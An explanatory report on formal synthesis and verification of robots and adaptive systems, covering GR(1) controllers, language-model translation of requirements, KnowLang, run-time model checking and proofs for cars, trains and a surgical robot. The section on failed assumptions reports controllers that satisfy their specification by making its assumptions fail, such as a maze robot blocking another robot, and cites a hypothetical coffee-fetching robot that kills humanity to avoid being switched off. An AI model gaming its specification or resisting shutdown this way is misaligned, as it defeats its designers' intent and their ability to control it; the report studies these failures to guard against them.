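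This works quickly only because the specification has a restricted form. For full linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic of "always", "next" and "eventually", synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. If a formula of length n took exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps, one of length 3 would take 256 steps and one of length 6 about 18 billion billion. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Amir Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar published an efficient algorithm for a fragment of LTL called GR(1), short for "general reactivity of rank 1". Each side of a GR(1) specification may contain only starting conditions, rules relating one step to the next, and goals to reach again and again. The algorithm can therefore search the game directly, without first building a large automaton to track progress through an arbitrary formula.

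Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) applied this algorithm to mobile robots in *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning*. They reported that its running time grows with the cube of the number of states, though in later versions it grows only with the square. GR(1) cannot express every requirement, such as that something become true at an unknown time and then stay true forever, but they found that it could express most of the robot tasks they met. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, a 2026 paper, still says that practical work often keeps to such fragments because of the computation full LTL requires.

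### When the assumption fails

Suppose the door to B jams shut. An "if … then" statement with a false first half is true whether or not its second half is true, so the specification now requires no searching. The robot waits in the hall forever and leaves room A unsearched too, although its entrance is clear.

The designer could try to repair this by requiring the robot to search A unconditionally, but the robot would lose the game again, because the environment can open B's door only while the robot is in A and shut it before the robot arrives. The designer would need further assumptions, such as that the door stays open long enough for the robot to reach it and never traps the robot inside. Each assumption helps make a controller possible, but the guarantee no longer holds if the building violates it.

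A different failure occurs when the environment does something the model rules out. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas had a robot look for a character called Nemo in four of twelve regions, and assumed that its sensor could detect him only in those four. If the sensor reports Nemo in another region, such as region 9, the controller has no instruction to follow and the run stops. The same is likely if someone picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere. Stopping may be acceptable for a robot in a corridor, but an aircraft needs a safer response.

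The robot can also cause the assumption to fail. If B's door swings outwards, a robot parked in front of it keeps the door shut. The assumption is then false, which makes the whole specification true, and the robot never has to search again.

Synthesis tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy their specification by making its assumptions fail, according to Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019). Their paper, *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describes an example in which a tool called slugs generated a controller for one of two robots in a six-cell maze. The controlled robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the other robot would keep visiting the remaining two. Both had to pass through the middle, so the sensible strategy was to take turns. Instead, the controlled robot waited for the other to move up, then drove into one of the corners the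 other needed and stayed there forever. If the other robot was slow to start, the controlled robot blocked the middle passage. Either way the assumption failed, so the controller was formally correct even though its robot never completed its patrol.

The paper also gives an algorithm that accepts a strategy only if, at every point, the environment can still satisfy its assumptions. On the maze, it found the turn-taking strategy, and the computation it needs grows with the size of the problem at the same rate as before. The algorithm prevents the controller from making the assumptions impossible to satisfy, but it doesn't help when they fail for another reason, such as a door jamming by itself.

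People worry about similar loopholes in much more capable machines. At a 2024 seminar that Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues recorded in *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, Jan Kretinsky of Masaryk University described a hypothetical robot that must fetch coffee and eliminates humanity so that nobody can switch it off first. In the maze example, an ordinary tool generated the robot's controller from an ordinary specification.

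### What the method could handle

Fainekos, Girard and colleagues had earlier given up some of the speed of standard planning methods to allow more complex goals, such as visiting rooms in a complicated order. Their robot followed the same plan whatever happened around it. The 2009 paper improved on this with a robot that reacted to what it sensed.

Its largest worked example was a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points through 35 connected regions, under ten rules. The first version of the rules produced no controller because they conflicted when the robot saw a dog and a cat at once. One rule forbade herding the two together, but two others required the robot to start herding each animal on sight, and their exceptions did not cover this case. The researchers added an exception and got a controller. Testing would have exposed the conflict only if a dog and a cat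 had appeared together. The 2018 survey by Kress-Gazit and colleagues treats this kind of feedback as a main benefit of synthesis and describes tools that explain why a task is impossible and suggest changes.

The method had three main limits. The first was state explosion. In 2009 a desktop computer took a few seconds to generate a controller with a few hundred states and about an hour to generate one with 50,000. The patrol example has only six states, but a version with twenty rooms, each with its own door, has about 22 million.

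Second, synthesis needs a finite map, while robots move continuously. Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas divided the floor into polygons and relied on existing low-level controllers that provably take a robot from any point in one polygon to the next. That suits a simple robot that can move in any direction. For more complicated machines, engineers may have to divide every quantity that describes the robot's state into intervals, which together form a grid. With ten intervals each, two quantities give 100 cells, and the six joint angles of a robot arm give a million, not counting speeds. An ordinary motion planner avoids the grid, but according to the 2018 survey, the guarantees then become weaker or disappear.

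The third limit was sensing. The 2009 paper assumed yes-or-no sensors that are always right, and left sensor errors to future research. The Liverpool group had stated its theorems in terms of what the agent believes, whereas the formula in the 2009 paper is about the door itself, and the proof assumes that the robot's reading of the door is true.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

These limits have eased but remain. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, conclude that uncertainty, inaccurate models and computational demands still restrict synthesis in real systems. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, also from 2026, adds that turning a task into a finite game can require a lot of computation when several other agents are moving.

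Some of the progress has come from handling assumptions more honestly. If a robot's sensors are noisy, researchers can offer a probabilistic guarantee instead of a certain one. For an underwater vehicle in currents whose exact strength is unknown, Tumova and colleagues describe an algorithm that looks for the strongest disturbance under which the vehicle can still complete its task. The operator can compare that figure with the day's conditions and decide whether to launch. In another of their examples, robots on a laboratory platform that imitates weightlessness pushed a floating object to a series of places. The plan's simplified physics did not match the real collisions closely enough, so the robots had to replan as they went.

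In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) had the robot detect that an assumption had failed, weaken it to allow what had just happened, and search for a new skill that would make the task possible again. *INPROVF* (2025) uses language models for this kind of repair. It also lists earlier controllers that keep to their safety rules while an assumption is temporarily violated. Such work makes a failed assumption less damaging, but somebody still has to build the new skill, and its description must match what the robot can physically do.

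### Requirements written by a language model

Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas acknowledged that writing these formulas takes experience. Even specialists make mistakes. Tumova and colleagues, for example, wanted a robot to avoid an epoxy floor but wrote ¬□ epoxy, which only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some point. The correct formula is □ ¬epoxy, which requires it to be off the epoxy at all times. A controller generated from the printed formula could let the robot cross the epoxy and still be correct by construction.

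By 2010 a tool called LTLMoP let users write requirements in a restricted form of English. Language models now accept ordinary English, and *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the resulting formula is right on three sets of instructions. A translation counted as correct only if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula, meaning that exactly the same sequences of events satisfy both. The study tested large commercial models, small language models that can run on a robot, and the team's own classifier, which picks the parts of a formula from fixed options instead of generating text.

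| Translator | Robot errands (678 instructions) | Unfamiliar nested formulas (1,992) | Mine-rover commands (599) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, in the cloud | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, in the cloud | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| The purpose-built classifier, run locally | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model trained for the task, run locally | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

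The highest score is for the mine rover, whose possible commands the researchers had defined in advance. Even there, if errors are independent, the best translator has about an even chance of getting at least one of 25 commands wrong. A language model had also paraphrased the test commands, and the researchers noted that instructions written by people are scarce. They didn't measure how often human experts get the same formulas wrong, so the figures don't show whether the models are worse than the people they would replace.

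The errors matter because nothing later in the process catches them. One of the study's examples is "Visit street 5 while ensuring you never enter parking lot 2", which becomes:

◇ street_5 ∧ □ ¬parking_lot_2

Suppose a translator instead produced a formula that forbids the parking lot only until the robot reaches street 5. That formula is well-formed, and a synthesis tool would generate a controller that provably satisfies it. The robot would avoid the parking lot until it reached street 5 and might then drive into the lot. The classifier always outputs a well-formed formula, but this does not guarantee that the formula has the right meaning.

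One precaution is to have a person check the translation. For *T3 Planner*, a 2025 system for robot motion, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the formulas and annotators who knew formal methods checked them. This saves the experts some writing time, but users without that training still need an expert. Tumova and colleagues also cite research that aims to guarantee the translation itself.

Generating a robot's controller from temporal-logic requirements is *demonstrated*. Researchers have done it for many simulated robots, for laboratory machines and, in a 2016 case study, for a forklift made of Lego. No product or service depended on any of these controllers. Industry has taken an interest. A Caltech project page lists work on another fast fragment of temporal logic under Boeing, though it reports only simulation results. At the 2024 seminar, Michaela Klauck of Bosch said that recurring problems often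 still keep companies from using formal methods in practice. Her examples from autonomous driving concerned testing controllers and model checking existing code, not generating new code. Translation from English by language models is also *demonstrated*, with the error rates above. Kress-Gazit's larger aim of letting users bypass manual programming and testing is *not delivered*, because someone still has to check whether the doors in a particular building behave as the specification assumes.

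## Knowledge bases and run-time models for systems that adapt

A synthesised controller follows the same rules for as long as it runs, even if a jammed door has made them useless. An adaptive system can change its own behaviour, so it might find another way round. But the program running a month later may differ from the one engineers checked before delivery.

*Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime* (Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2012) is mainly about programs that begin to violate their requirements because their environment no longer matches the assumptions behind their design. Developers traditionally withdraw such software, change it, retest it and reinstall it, which is too slow for a system that has to run continuously and adapt within seconds.

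Engineers can verify every possible adaptation in advance if there are few of them. But the number of configurations multiplies with each added component, as it did with the door locks, and each configuration has its own states to search. In the early 2010s, one group of researchers proposed giving the system an explicit logical description of its goals and hazards. Another proposed repeating the verification while the system ran.

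### Situations, policies and beliefs

Emil Vassev and Mike Hinchey at Lero made the first proposal. Vassev told MIRI that AI requires knowledge representation, which he compared to a formal specification of the machine's "brain". KnowLang, their language for writing such specifications, came from ASCENS, a European research project on swarms of cooperating components. KnowLang's layered structure is based on that of ASSL, an earlier language that Vassev had used to prototype NASA missions.

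Hinchey and Vassev (2023), in *KnowLang*, give the most recent full account. The parts that control adaptation are:

- A **state** is an expression that is true or false at any moment. For example, *ArrivedOnTime* is true if a car has arrived and the journey took no longer than planned.
- A **goal** is a change into a desired state, sometimes from a specified starting state.
- A **situation** is a state together with the actions that led to it and the actions now possible.
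- A **policy** lists the situations that trigger it, the goal it serves, and the actions to take under various conditions.
- A **belief** is a probability attached to the link between a situation and a policy, or between a condition and its actions. The system prefers the option with the highest figure and revises the figures after seeing the results.

One example is a robot that carries items from A to B by either of two routes. The designer gives the shorter route the higher belief. If the robot keeps finding that route blocked, the belief falls until the robot tries the longer route first. An engineer can read the policies and see why the robot changed its route.

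A policy can be readable without being verified. *Modeling Self-adaptation* (Vassev, 2018) describes a simulated car that gets a flat tyre while approaching a crosswalk. The designer's preferred response, with a probability of 0.5, was to block any increase in speed, then steer right, then stop. Another option, with a probability of 0.2, was to steer right and stop before blocking acceleration. After simulated rain, snow and ice, the system had learned to try this second option first, which Vassev described as the safest.

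The experimenters entered the conditions at a command line and supplied the feedback on the program's actions themselves. The test shows that the program can reorder its preferences, but it is weak evidence about how to stop a car on a wet road. It also illustrates the problem with proof, because a check of the car's original first choice would not have covered what the car did after the preferences changed. Vassev conceded that unforeseen behaviour "cannot be model-checked" and recommended simulating and testing it instead.

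A proof could remain valid despite this kind of learning if the checker ignored the probabilities and assumed that the car may choose any listed option at any time, which would be a sound over-approximation. If every option is safe, it doesn't matter which one the car learns to prefer. But the checker would reject an option that is safe only on dry roads unless the policy restricted it to dry roads. KnowLang also has an operator that assembles new sequences from the available actions, which would greatly increase the number of options to check. Vassev and Hinchey did not report a proof of this kind.

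### From a hazard to a 20 mph rule

In the MIRI interview, Vassev described a four-stage process for deciding which situations to include. Engineers identify the hazards, work out how each could arise, determine what the system must be able to do to stay safe, and write requirements that prevent accidents or limit their harm. Lero developed a fuller method, Autonomy Requirements Engineering, in a joint project with the European Space Agency. Vassev said it combines a generic list of requirements for autonomous systems with a model of the particular system's goals.

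For a car near a school, the hazard might be a child running into the road. It could lead to an injury if the car is going too fast to stop, so the car must be able to recognise the place and slow down. This leads to Vassev's 20 mph rule, which he applied near children as well as near schools. He defined one relevant situation as the car passing a school with all its systems working. A simple formal version would be:

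□ ((operational ∧ (nearSchool ∨ nearChildren)) → speed ≤ 20)

where ∨ means "or". Since no car can drop from 40 mph to 20 instantly, an engineer would have to define "near" broadly enough to leave room for braking. The terms get their meaning from different places:

| Term | What defines it | What supplies its value on the road |
|---|---|---|
| □, ∧, ∨, →, ≤ | Logic and arithmetic | Nothing; the meaning is fixed |
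| speed | Physics | A speed sensor |
| nearSchool | A distance chosen by the engineer, such as 150 metres | Satellite positioning and a map |
| nearChildren | A chosen distance from a child, but no formula defines "child" | Cameras and the software that interprets them |
| operational | A list of faults chosen by the engineer | The car's own diagnostics |

Logic defines only how the terms combine. In KnowLang, a construct called a metric connects a sensor reading to a symbol, but the language's designers assumed that other software would read the sensor. If the map omits a new nursery school and the cameras miss the children outside, a car passing at 40 mph satisfies the formula. The later section on learned components discusses the cameras further.

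Because the left side of the formula includes the word *operational*, it is false if the brakes fail, and the rule then requires nothing. Vassev had a separate rule for that case, which turns off the engine if the brakes malfunction near pedestrians. Someone has to anticipate each kind of failure and write a rule for it, and a car that obeys all of these rules can still injure a child at 20 mph.

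Vassev doubted that deductive proofs could establish more than simple properties. He applied this doubt to the school example, where some premises might support the desired conclusion while others led to a contradiction. That seems too pessimistic for the speed rule alone, which a model checker could check for a controller with a modest number of states. His doubt is more plausible for a large knowledge base whose policies interact.

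### Where the 99% came from

Vassev gave his figure of "up to 99% safety guarantee" when Muehlhauser asked how much confidence formal methods add. Muehlhauser had described a hypothetical space probe with a 70% chance of completing its mission after testing alone and a 90% chance after testing and verification. Vassev replied that formal methods help find flaws before anyone writes the code, improve the design through better requirements, and generate better tests. His intuition was that together these benefits "may help us" reach the 99%.

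He did not say what the percentage measured. For a single space mission, a 99% chance of success would be excellent. For a car that makes two journeys a day, a 1% chance of an accident on each would mean an accident about every fifty days. He also gave no figure for the same system without formal methods, so his answer doesn't show how much they add. The figure was an off-the-cuff reply to a request for an "intuitive sense", so it would be unfair to treat it as a research result. Vassev and Hinchey's *Adaptation to the Unforeseen* (2017) repeated the three benefits almost word for word, but replaced the 99% with "considerably higher safe autonomy".

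### Using stability to shrink the task

Vassev thought that borrowing from stability theory was a promising idea that researchers were neglecting. An engineer designing an autopilot asks whether the aircraft returns to level flight after a gust of wind, rather than listing every position the aircraft could be in.

An equilibrium is stable if, for every distance ε, there is a distance δ such that a system starting within δ of the equilibrium always stays within ε of it. It is asymptotically stable if it is stable and a system that starts close enough converges to it. Suppose a car's speed controller aims for 20 mph, and its error e changes at a rate of −0.5e per second. An error of 4 mph shrinks to about 1.5 mph after two seconds. Because the coefficient is negative, every starting error shrinks toward zero. With many variables, engineers approximate the equations near the equilibrium by a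 matrix. If all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, the equilibrium is asymptotically stable.

*Verification of adaptive systems* (2012), which Vassev co-wrote, proposed combining such analysis with conventional verification, large computer simulations and monitors that watch the system in operation. The abstract called this "a complete approach". In 2018, Vassev and Hinchey presented a version in *Stability Analysis for Adaptive Behavior*. Engineers would divide the system into stable and unstable parts, model-check the stable parts, reduce the number of states in the unstable parts and simulate what was left.

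Using proof for a system's stable behaviour and simulation for its unstable behaviour would save work, but it would limit proof to the easier part. Vassev and Hinchey expected instability to make a system adapt, so the evidence for its adaptive behaviour would be statistical.

They also had trouble transferring the theory to KnowLang. In the speed example, the equation shows that 20 mph is stable. In KnowLang, the researchers designated the states in a goal, and the policies that serve it, as points of stability because this was the expected behaviour. The definition of stability also needs a measure of distance, but a KnowLang state is either true or false. Vassev and Hinchey acknowledged that they still had to determine the distances and paths between states and develop the techniques for reducing the number of states. Even a finished version would prove stability rather than safety, since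 a car that holds a steady 60 mph past a school is stable but unsafe.

In their 2023 account, Hinchey and Vassev still listed the full implementation of KnowLang's reasoning program, with tools and a test bed for verification, as future work. In describing the language's impact, Lero mentions simulations of the three ASCENS case studies, one of them Volkswagen's electric-vehicle platform, and several proof-of-concept studies, but names no product or service that uses KnowLang. KnowLang is *demonstrated* as a way to describe and simulate adaptive behaviour. A formal guarantee that a system controlled by KnowLang remains safe as it adapts is *not delivered*, and neither is the use of stability theory to make such a guarantee practical.

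### Repeating the proof while the system runs

Calinescu and colleagues accepted that a proof would go out of date and proposed renewing it automatically. Their method, quantitative verification at run time, uses a probabilistic model of the software and its surroundings. One component monitors the system and updates the model's probabilities. A model checker then tests whether the system still meets its requirements and, if it doesn't, looks for a configuration that would.

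Suppose a web service answers each request by calling three other services in turn. They succeed with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.995, and the requirement is that at least 96% of requests succeed. If failures are independent, the chance of success is:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 ≈ 0.965

so the requirement holds. Then the second service gets worse and its probability falls to 0.97. The product is now about 0.955, which is too low, so the system must reconfigure. If another company offers the same service with a success rate of 0.985, switching to it raises the product to 0.970. The checker confirms this before the system makes the change.

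Three multiplications hardly need a model checker, but real systems have branches and loops. The main example in the 2012 article is a medical-assistance system that analyses a patient's data and may change the patient's drugs, raise an alarm or do nothing. A patient can also trigger the alarm directly. One requirement limits the probability that an analysis is followed by a failed alarm, which is:

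(1 − y) × 0.12 × x

Here y is the failure rate of the analysis service, 0.12 is the share of successful analyses that call for an alarm, and x is the failure rate of the alarm. With y at 0.02 and x at 0.01, the result is about 0.0012. If a patient presses the alarm button and the alarm fails, the monitor raises its estimate of x. The checker can then predict that alarms after an analysis will be too unreliable, before any of them has failed.

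The formula also shows why one requirement is rarely enough. As the analysis service gets worse, y rises and the result falls. If the analysis never works, no alarm follows it, so the requirement is satisfied. The designers therefore need a separate requirement that the analysis be reliable.

Speed was the main practical concern. Calinescu and colleagues reported acceptable overheads for small and medium-sized systems. For larger ones, they pointed to research on deriving a formula like the one above before the system starts, so that the running system only has to insert the latest values. This takes almost no time, whatever the system's size. Another technique cut verification time by up to a factor of a hundred by rechecking only the parts of the model that a change affects.

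### How far the model can lag behind

The 2012 article promised "irrefutable proof" that the reconfigured software meets its requirements. The proof is only as good as the estimated probabilities, and Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, warn that inaccurate or outdated values lead to wrong decisions about adaptation. A common way to update an estimate is:

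new estimate = (n₀p₀ + s) / (n₀ + n)

where p₀ is the earlier estimate, n₀ is the weight given to it, and s is the number of successes in n new observations.

In the web-service example, the second service must succeed at least 97.46% of the time for the whole system to reach 96%. Suppose the earlier estimate of 0.98 has a weight of 1,000 observations, and the true rate suddenly drops to 0.97. If the new results match that rate, about 1,190 more requests must arrive before the estimate falls below the threshold. Until then, the checker wrongly reports that the requirement holds. With a weight of only 100, the system reacts after about 119 requests, but it is also more likely to react to chance failures. If the true rate is still 0.98, there is about a one-in-seven chance that four or more of the next hundred requests will fail, which is enough to trigger a needless change.

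A busy website may collect 1,190 observations in a second, while a robot that meets a dangerous situation once a month would need about a century to collect as many. Run-time verification therefore suits frequent, minor failures much better than rare, serious ones.

Gerasimou and Zhao tried to improve the starting estimates. Their example is a fruit-picking robot that positions itself, reaches for a fruit and sometimes tries again after a miss. Experts may not know how often the arm misses, but they may know that about 80% of 200 past missions succeeded and that missions took 4.75 seconds on average. Their tool searches for probabilities that reproduce those figures, then uses them to predict unmeasured quantities such as energy consumption.

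Many different behaviours could produce the same success rate. The robot would succeed 80% of the time if it reached the right position 80% of the time and never missed, or if it reached it 90% of the time, missed one fruit in five and retried after five misses in nine. It would use different amounts of energy in the two cases. The tool therefore returns a set of candidates, which the mission time helps to narrow. Gerasimou and Zhao tested it on versions of this robot and of a currency-trading system.

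### Checking controllers that a language model wrote

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, October 2026) combines run-time checking with language models. A language model writes a controller as a short list of rules, such as "take any move that brings you closer to the goal and cannot slip into the path of the moving obstacle". Before each run in a new environment, the model checker PRISM tests whether the current rules meet the requirements there. If they fail, the system tries other lists from its library, and if those fail too, the language model writes a new one. The language model receives PRISM's results, which show which rule led to trouble and in which state.

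The main test was a robot on a grid that had to visit three places in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. The researchers generated controllers on small maps and tried them on others, many of them larger. Rules written by Claude Haiku 5.5 passed the check on 91% of the random maps and 89% of the maps with a regular layout. Controllers trained by reinforcement learning passed on 77% of the random maps and 60% of the regular ones. Checking a stored list took a median of 2.7 seconds, while generating a new one took over 13 minutes.

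The guarantee does not depend on trusting the language model. Its first drafts of the controller passed on average on at most half of the maps it had been shown, and the checker caught the failures. Unlike the translators in the previous section, the language model wrote only the controller, and people wrote the specification.

However, the specification only required the robot to avoid the obstacle with a probability of at least 0.7 on the way to each place, so a verified controller could collide on up to 30% of attempts at each leg. The model also assumed that the robot's slip probabilities were known and that the obstacle followed a fixed patrol route. No controller passed on long games of Pac-Man, although at the shorter of the two lengths only near-perfect play would have met the requirement.

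When the system cannot find a verified controller, it postpones the run by default. An aircraft already in the air would need a backup of the kind discussed under monitors. The system also checks only before each run, so if the obstacle changes its route partway through, the proof again no longer matches the surroundings.

### What companies rely on

Adaptive software is common in industry, especially in cloud computing, where services add servers when demand rises. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), a survey of the field, describes how model checking can support the decision to add servers. Companies generally use a simpler method, comparing a measurement such as processor load with a threshold.

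For *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022), Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues asked practitioners how they ensured they could trust self-adaptive systems. The 91 who gave usable answers mentioned 152 techniques. Extensive testing came up 58 times, monitoring and alerts 27 times, and human supervision 22 times. Verification came up three times, and one of the answers quoted under that heading referred to "some human verification" by an operations team, which is not a formal method. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, so if anything, people familiar with academic methods probably made up a larger share of the sample than of the industry as a whole.

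The survey ended in July 2022, and companies may have changed their practice since. But the 2026 studies also report only benchmarks and case studies. Although the method has been demonstrated, none of the work described here identifies an operating product or service that depends on quantitative verification at run time. Most of the adaptive systems in the survey manage computing resources, where an overloaded server is a nuisance that engineers can fix after an alert. This may explain why so few companies have felt a need for proof.

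## Proving that a vehicle's motion is safe

A proof that a car is safe has to cover its physical motion as well as its program, because a car that starts braking too late will hit something whatever its software does next. The proof has to include where each decision could put the car several seconds later.

André Platzer wrote the equations of motion into the program itself, whereas the methods described so far mostly left motion out of the proof. The resulting program models a hybrid system, in which discrete computation and continuous motion affect each other.

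Platzer began designing a logic for such models as a doctoral student, partly because, he told MIRI, someone had shown him a model of the European Train Control System. Its designers had picked critical values, such as the point at which a train starts to brake, more or less at random after a few simulations. A slightly higher speed was enough to cause a collision.

### Writing physics into a program

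Platzer's models are called hybrid programs, and the logic for proving things about them is differential dynamic logic. The programs have six basic constructs:

| Construct | Effect |
|---|---|
| a := −b | Sets a to −b immediately |
| ?Q | Continues only if Q is true; otherwise this run ends and no longer counts |
| α ; β | Runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β, with no rule about which |
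| α* | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| x′ = v, v′ = a & Q | Lets time pass while x changes at rate v and v at rate a, for as long as Q stays true |

A car approaching a stoplight is one of the examples in Platzer's *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012). The car is at position x with speed v, and the light is at position m. At least once every e seconds, the controller either accelerates at rate A or brakes at rate b. With *room* standing for a test that there is enough distance left to accelerate, the program is:

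( ((?room ; a := A) ∪ a := −b) ; t := 0 ; x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ e )*

The variable t is a clock that forces a new decision after at most e seconds. Braking has no test in front of it, so it is always available. The program specifies only when the car may accelerate, not when it does. A real cruise control might also consider fuel, comfort and the speed limit, but the proof covers it as long as it accelerates only when the test allows. The model is therefore a sound over-approximation of many controllers.

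If *car* is the name of this program, the safety claim for positive b and non-negative A is:

v² ≤ 2b(m − x) → [car] x ≤ m

The expression [car] means "after every run of car". Since a run may stop at any moment, the formula applies at every point in the journey. It means that if the car is initially able to stop before the light, it never passes the light.

### The braking distance

To find the right test, suppose the car accelerates and the controller makes no new decision for the full e seconds. The car travels ev + Ae²/2 and reaches a speed of v + Ae. Stopping from that speed takes a further (v + Ae)²/(2b). Adding the two distances and rearranging gives the condition for *room*:

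m − x ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Ae²/2 + ev)

The first term is the braking distance at the present speed. The second is the extra distance needed because the car may accelerate until the next decision. For a car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and e = 0.1 s, the first term is 40 metres and the second about 2.8, so the car may accelerate only if the light is at least 42.8 metres away. If it accelerates from exactly that distance, it travels 2.01 metres in 0.1 s and reaches 20.2 m/s. It then needs 40.8 metres to stop, which is the distance left to the light.

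This calculation covers one decision. To cover a journey with any number of decisions, the proof uses a loop invariant, here v² ≤ 2b(m − x), which means that the car could still stop in time if it braked now. The prover has to establish three things:

- The invariant holds at the start. The safety claim assumes this.
- One pass through the loop preserves it. If the car brakes, both sides of the inequality shrink at the same rate, 2bv, so the left side cannot overtake the right. If the car accelerates, the test has already ensured that the inequality will still hold up to e seconds later.
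- The invariant implies that the car has not passed the light. Since v² is never negative, m − x cannot be negative either.

If one pass preserves the invariant, so does any number of passes. The braking step compares two rates of change without solving the equations of motion, so the method can also work for harder physics, including equations whose solutions nobody can write down in a usable form.

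A car that never moves would satisfy the safety claim, so Platzer also proved that the car can get past any chosen point if the light is far enough ahead.

The braking rate b is an assumption about the tyres and the road. On a wet road b might be 3 m/s², and the formula then requires about 70 metres. A controller that still used 5 m/s² would allow the car to accelerate when it was 42.8 metres from the line. Even if the car braked as hard as possible from its next decision, it would cross the line at almost 13 m/s (29 mph). This would not contradict the theorem, which covers only cars that can brake at 5 m/s².

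The designer could assume braking at 3 m/s² in all weathers, but the car would then keep a longer distance than it needs on dry roads. The figure would still be too high for ice, where braking might reach only 1 m/s² and the braking distance alone would be 200 metres. Someone has to choose a figure and justify it with evidence from tyres and roads.

### What the prover does

Platzer's group built the theorem prover KeYmaera for this logic, and later its successor, KeYmaera X. The prover breaks a claim about a large program into claims about its parts until only statements of ordinary real-number arithmetic remain. An algorithm can in principle decide whether these statements are true, but its running time may grow doubly exponentially with the number of alternations between "for all" and "there exists". People often have to help by supplying an invariant or simplifying the arithmetic.

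According to Platzer's *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), the part of KeYmaera X that must be correct for its proofs to be sound has fewer than 2,000 lines of code. This core is a small trusted checker of the kind Schumann described. However, KeYmaera X relies on Mathematica or the solver Z3 for the remaining arithmetic. It can sometimes check their answers independently, but in practice only for problems of medium difficulty, so users have to trust the outside software for harder ones.

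### Trains

In 2009, Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System*, returned to the system that had prompted the logic. At its most advanced level, a radio controller sets how far each train may travel. If the permitted stretches of track never overlap and every train stays within its own, no two trains can collide. Their proof therefore had to cover only one train and its radio controller, however many trains were on the line.

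Platzer and Quesel first built a model from the official specification and found that it did not always prevent collisions, because the specification omitted two conditions. The first concerned when to brake and was the formula for the car with v² replaced by v² − d², where d is the speed allowed at the end of the permitted stretch. The second stopped the radio controller from issuing orders that a train could not physically obey, such as an instant stop. A standard can leave braking calculations to the manufacturers, so the omission doesn't show that real trains would have collided. But an engineer who implemented only the specification could have built an unsafe controller.

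With both conditions added, KeYmaera proved the main safety property in about four minutes without human guidance. Platzer and Quesel also proved that the conditions were no stricter than necessary. For example, if a train starts braking any later than the formula allows, it can break its speed limit or overrun. Some of the other proofs needed human help, including one that took 19 interventions to show that the simple model covered everything a more realistic speed controller could do.

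They then let wind, friction and other disturbances change the train's acceleration by up to u. In the formula, b becomes b − u and A becomes A + u. The same change would protect the car on the wet road. With b = 5 and u = 2, the car would need about 71.4 metres before accelerating. The theorem then holds for every road surface within that range, although someone still has to decide how large u should be.

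The group kept adding detail to its train models. Its web page *Case Study* lists a 2017 proof by Mitsch and colleagues for trains with air-pressure brakes and a further paper from 2022.

### A surgical robot

*Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm* (Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues, 2013) studied an experimental robot for surgery at the base of the skull. The surgeon and the robot both hold the surgical tool. Before the operation, the surgeon marks out a permitted volume with flat virtual walls. The tool should move freely in the middle of this volume, meet increasing resistance as it nears a wall, and stop at the wall.

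In an earlier trial on a cadaver, the walls had held, but near a wall the robot resisted movement in every direction, even away from it. The developers therefore wrote a new rule that removed only the part of the movement toward the wall. They noticed an irregularity where walls met at sharp angles but did not know whether it mattered in practice. They took the question to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which worked with Platzer's group.

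The first proof succeeded, but it assumed a single wall and a controller that reacts instantly. If the researchers had stopped there, their theorem would have been valid, but the design would still have had two faults.

One fault was in the timing. The robot began resisting at a fixed distance from the wall, but it could take up to 18.2 milliseconds to respond. If that distance were 5 millimetres, a tool moving at 30 centimetres a second could cross it before the robot responded. The other fault occurred where two walls met at a sharp angle. The robot corrected the tool's movement for each wall in turn. Because the walls partly faced each other, pushing the tool back from one could push it through the other, and the tool could slip out along the edge where they met.

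The researchers redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path until the next decision. The new controller multiplied the whole velocity by a damping factor instead of subtracting part of the movement, so a correction for one wall could slow the tool further but could not redirect it. They proved the new design safe for any number of walls at any angles. The proof had 140 main cases and 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

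This is good evidence that proof can find faults that careful developers have missed. It doesn't directly compare proof with testing, because the developers wrote the rule that caused the sharp-angle fault after the cadaver trial, so the trial could not have caught it. The theorem covers the algorithm, not the robot's code, and the model treats as constant a scale factor that changes with force in the real machine. *Formal Methods for Robotic System Control Software* (Kouskoulas, Platzer and Kazanzides, 2013) introduces engineers to the method using a version with one wall. The sharp-angle fault cannot occur in that version, so a proof about it could not reveal the fault.

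### Aircraft that are about to collide

The group's most important case was ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing for airliners. It tells pilots to climb or descend, or not to. Its designers had not written it with proof in mind. They estimated how likely aircraft are to climb, descend or turn, then used an optimisation method called a Markov decision process to calculate the best advice for each situation. They stored the results in a table that the system uses in flight. Researchers later trained neural networks to replace such tables, but the networks caused new difficulties.

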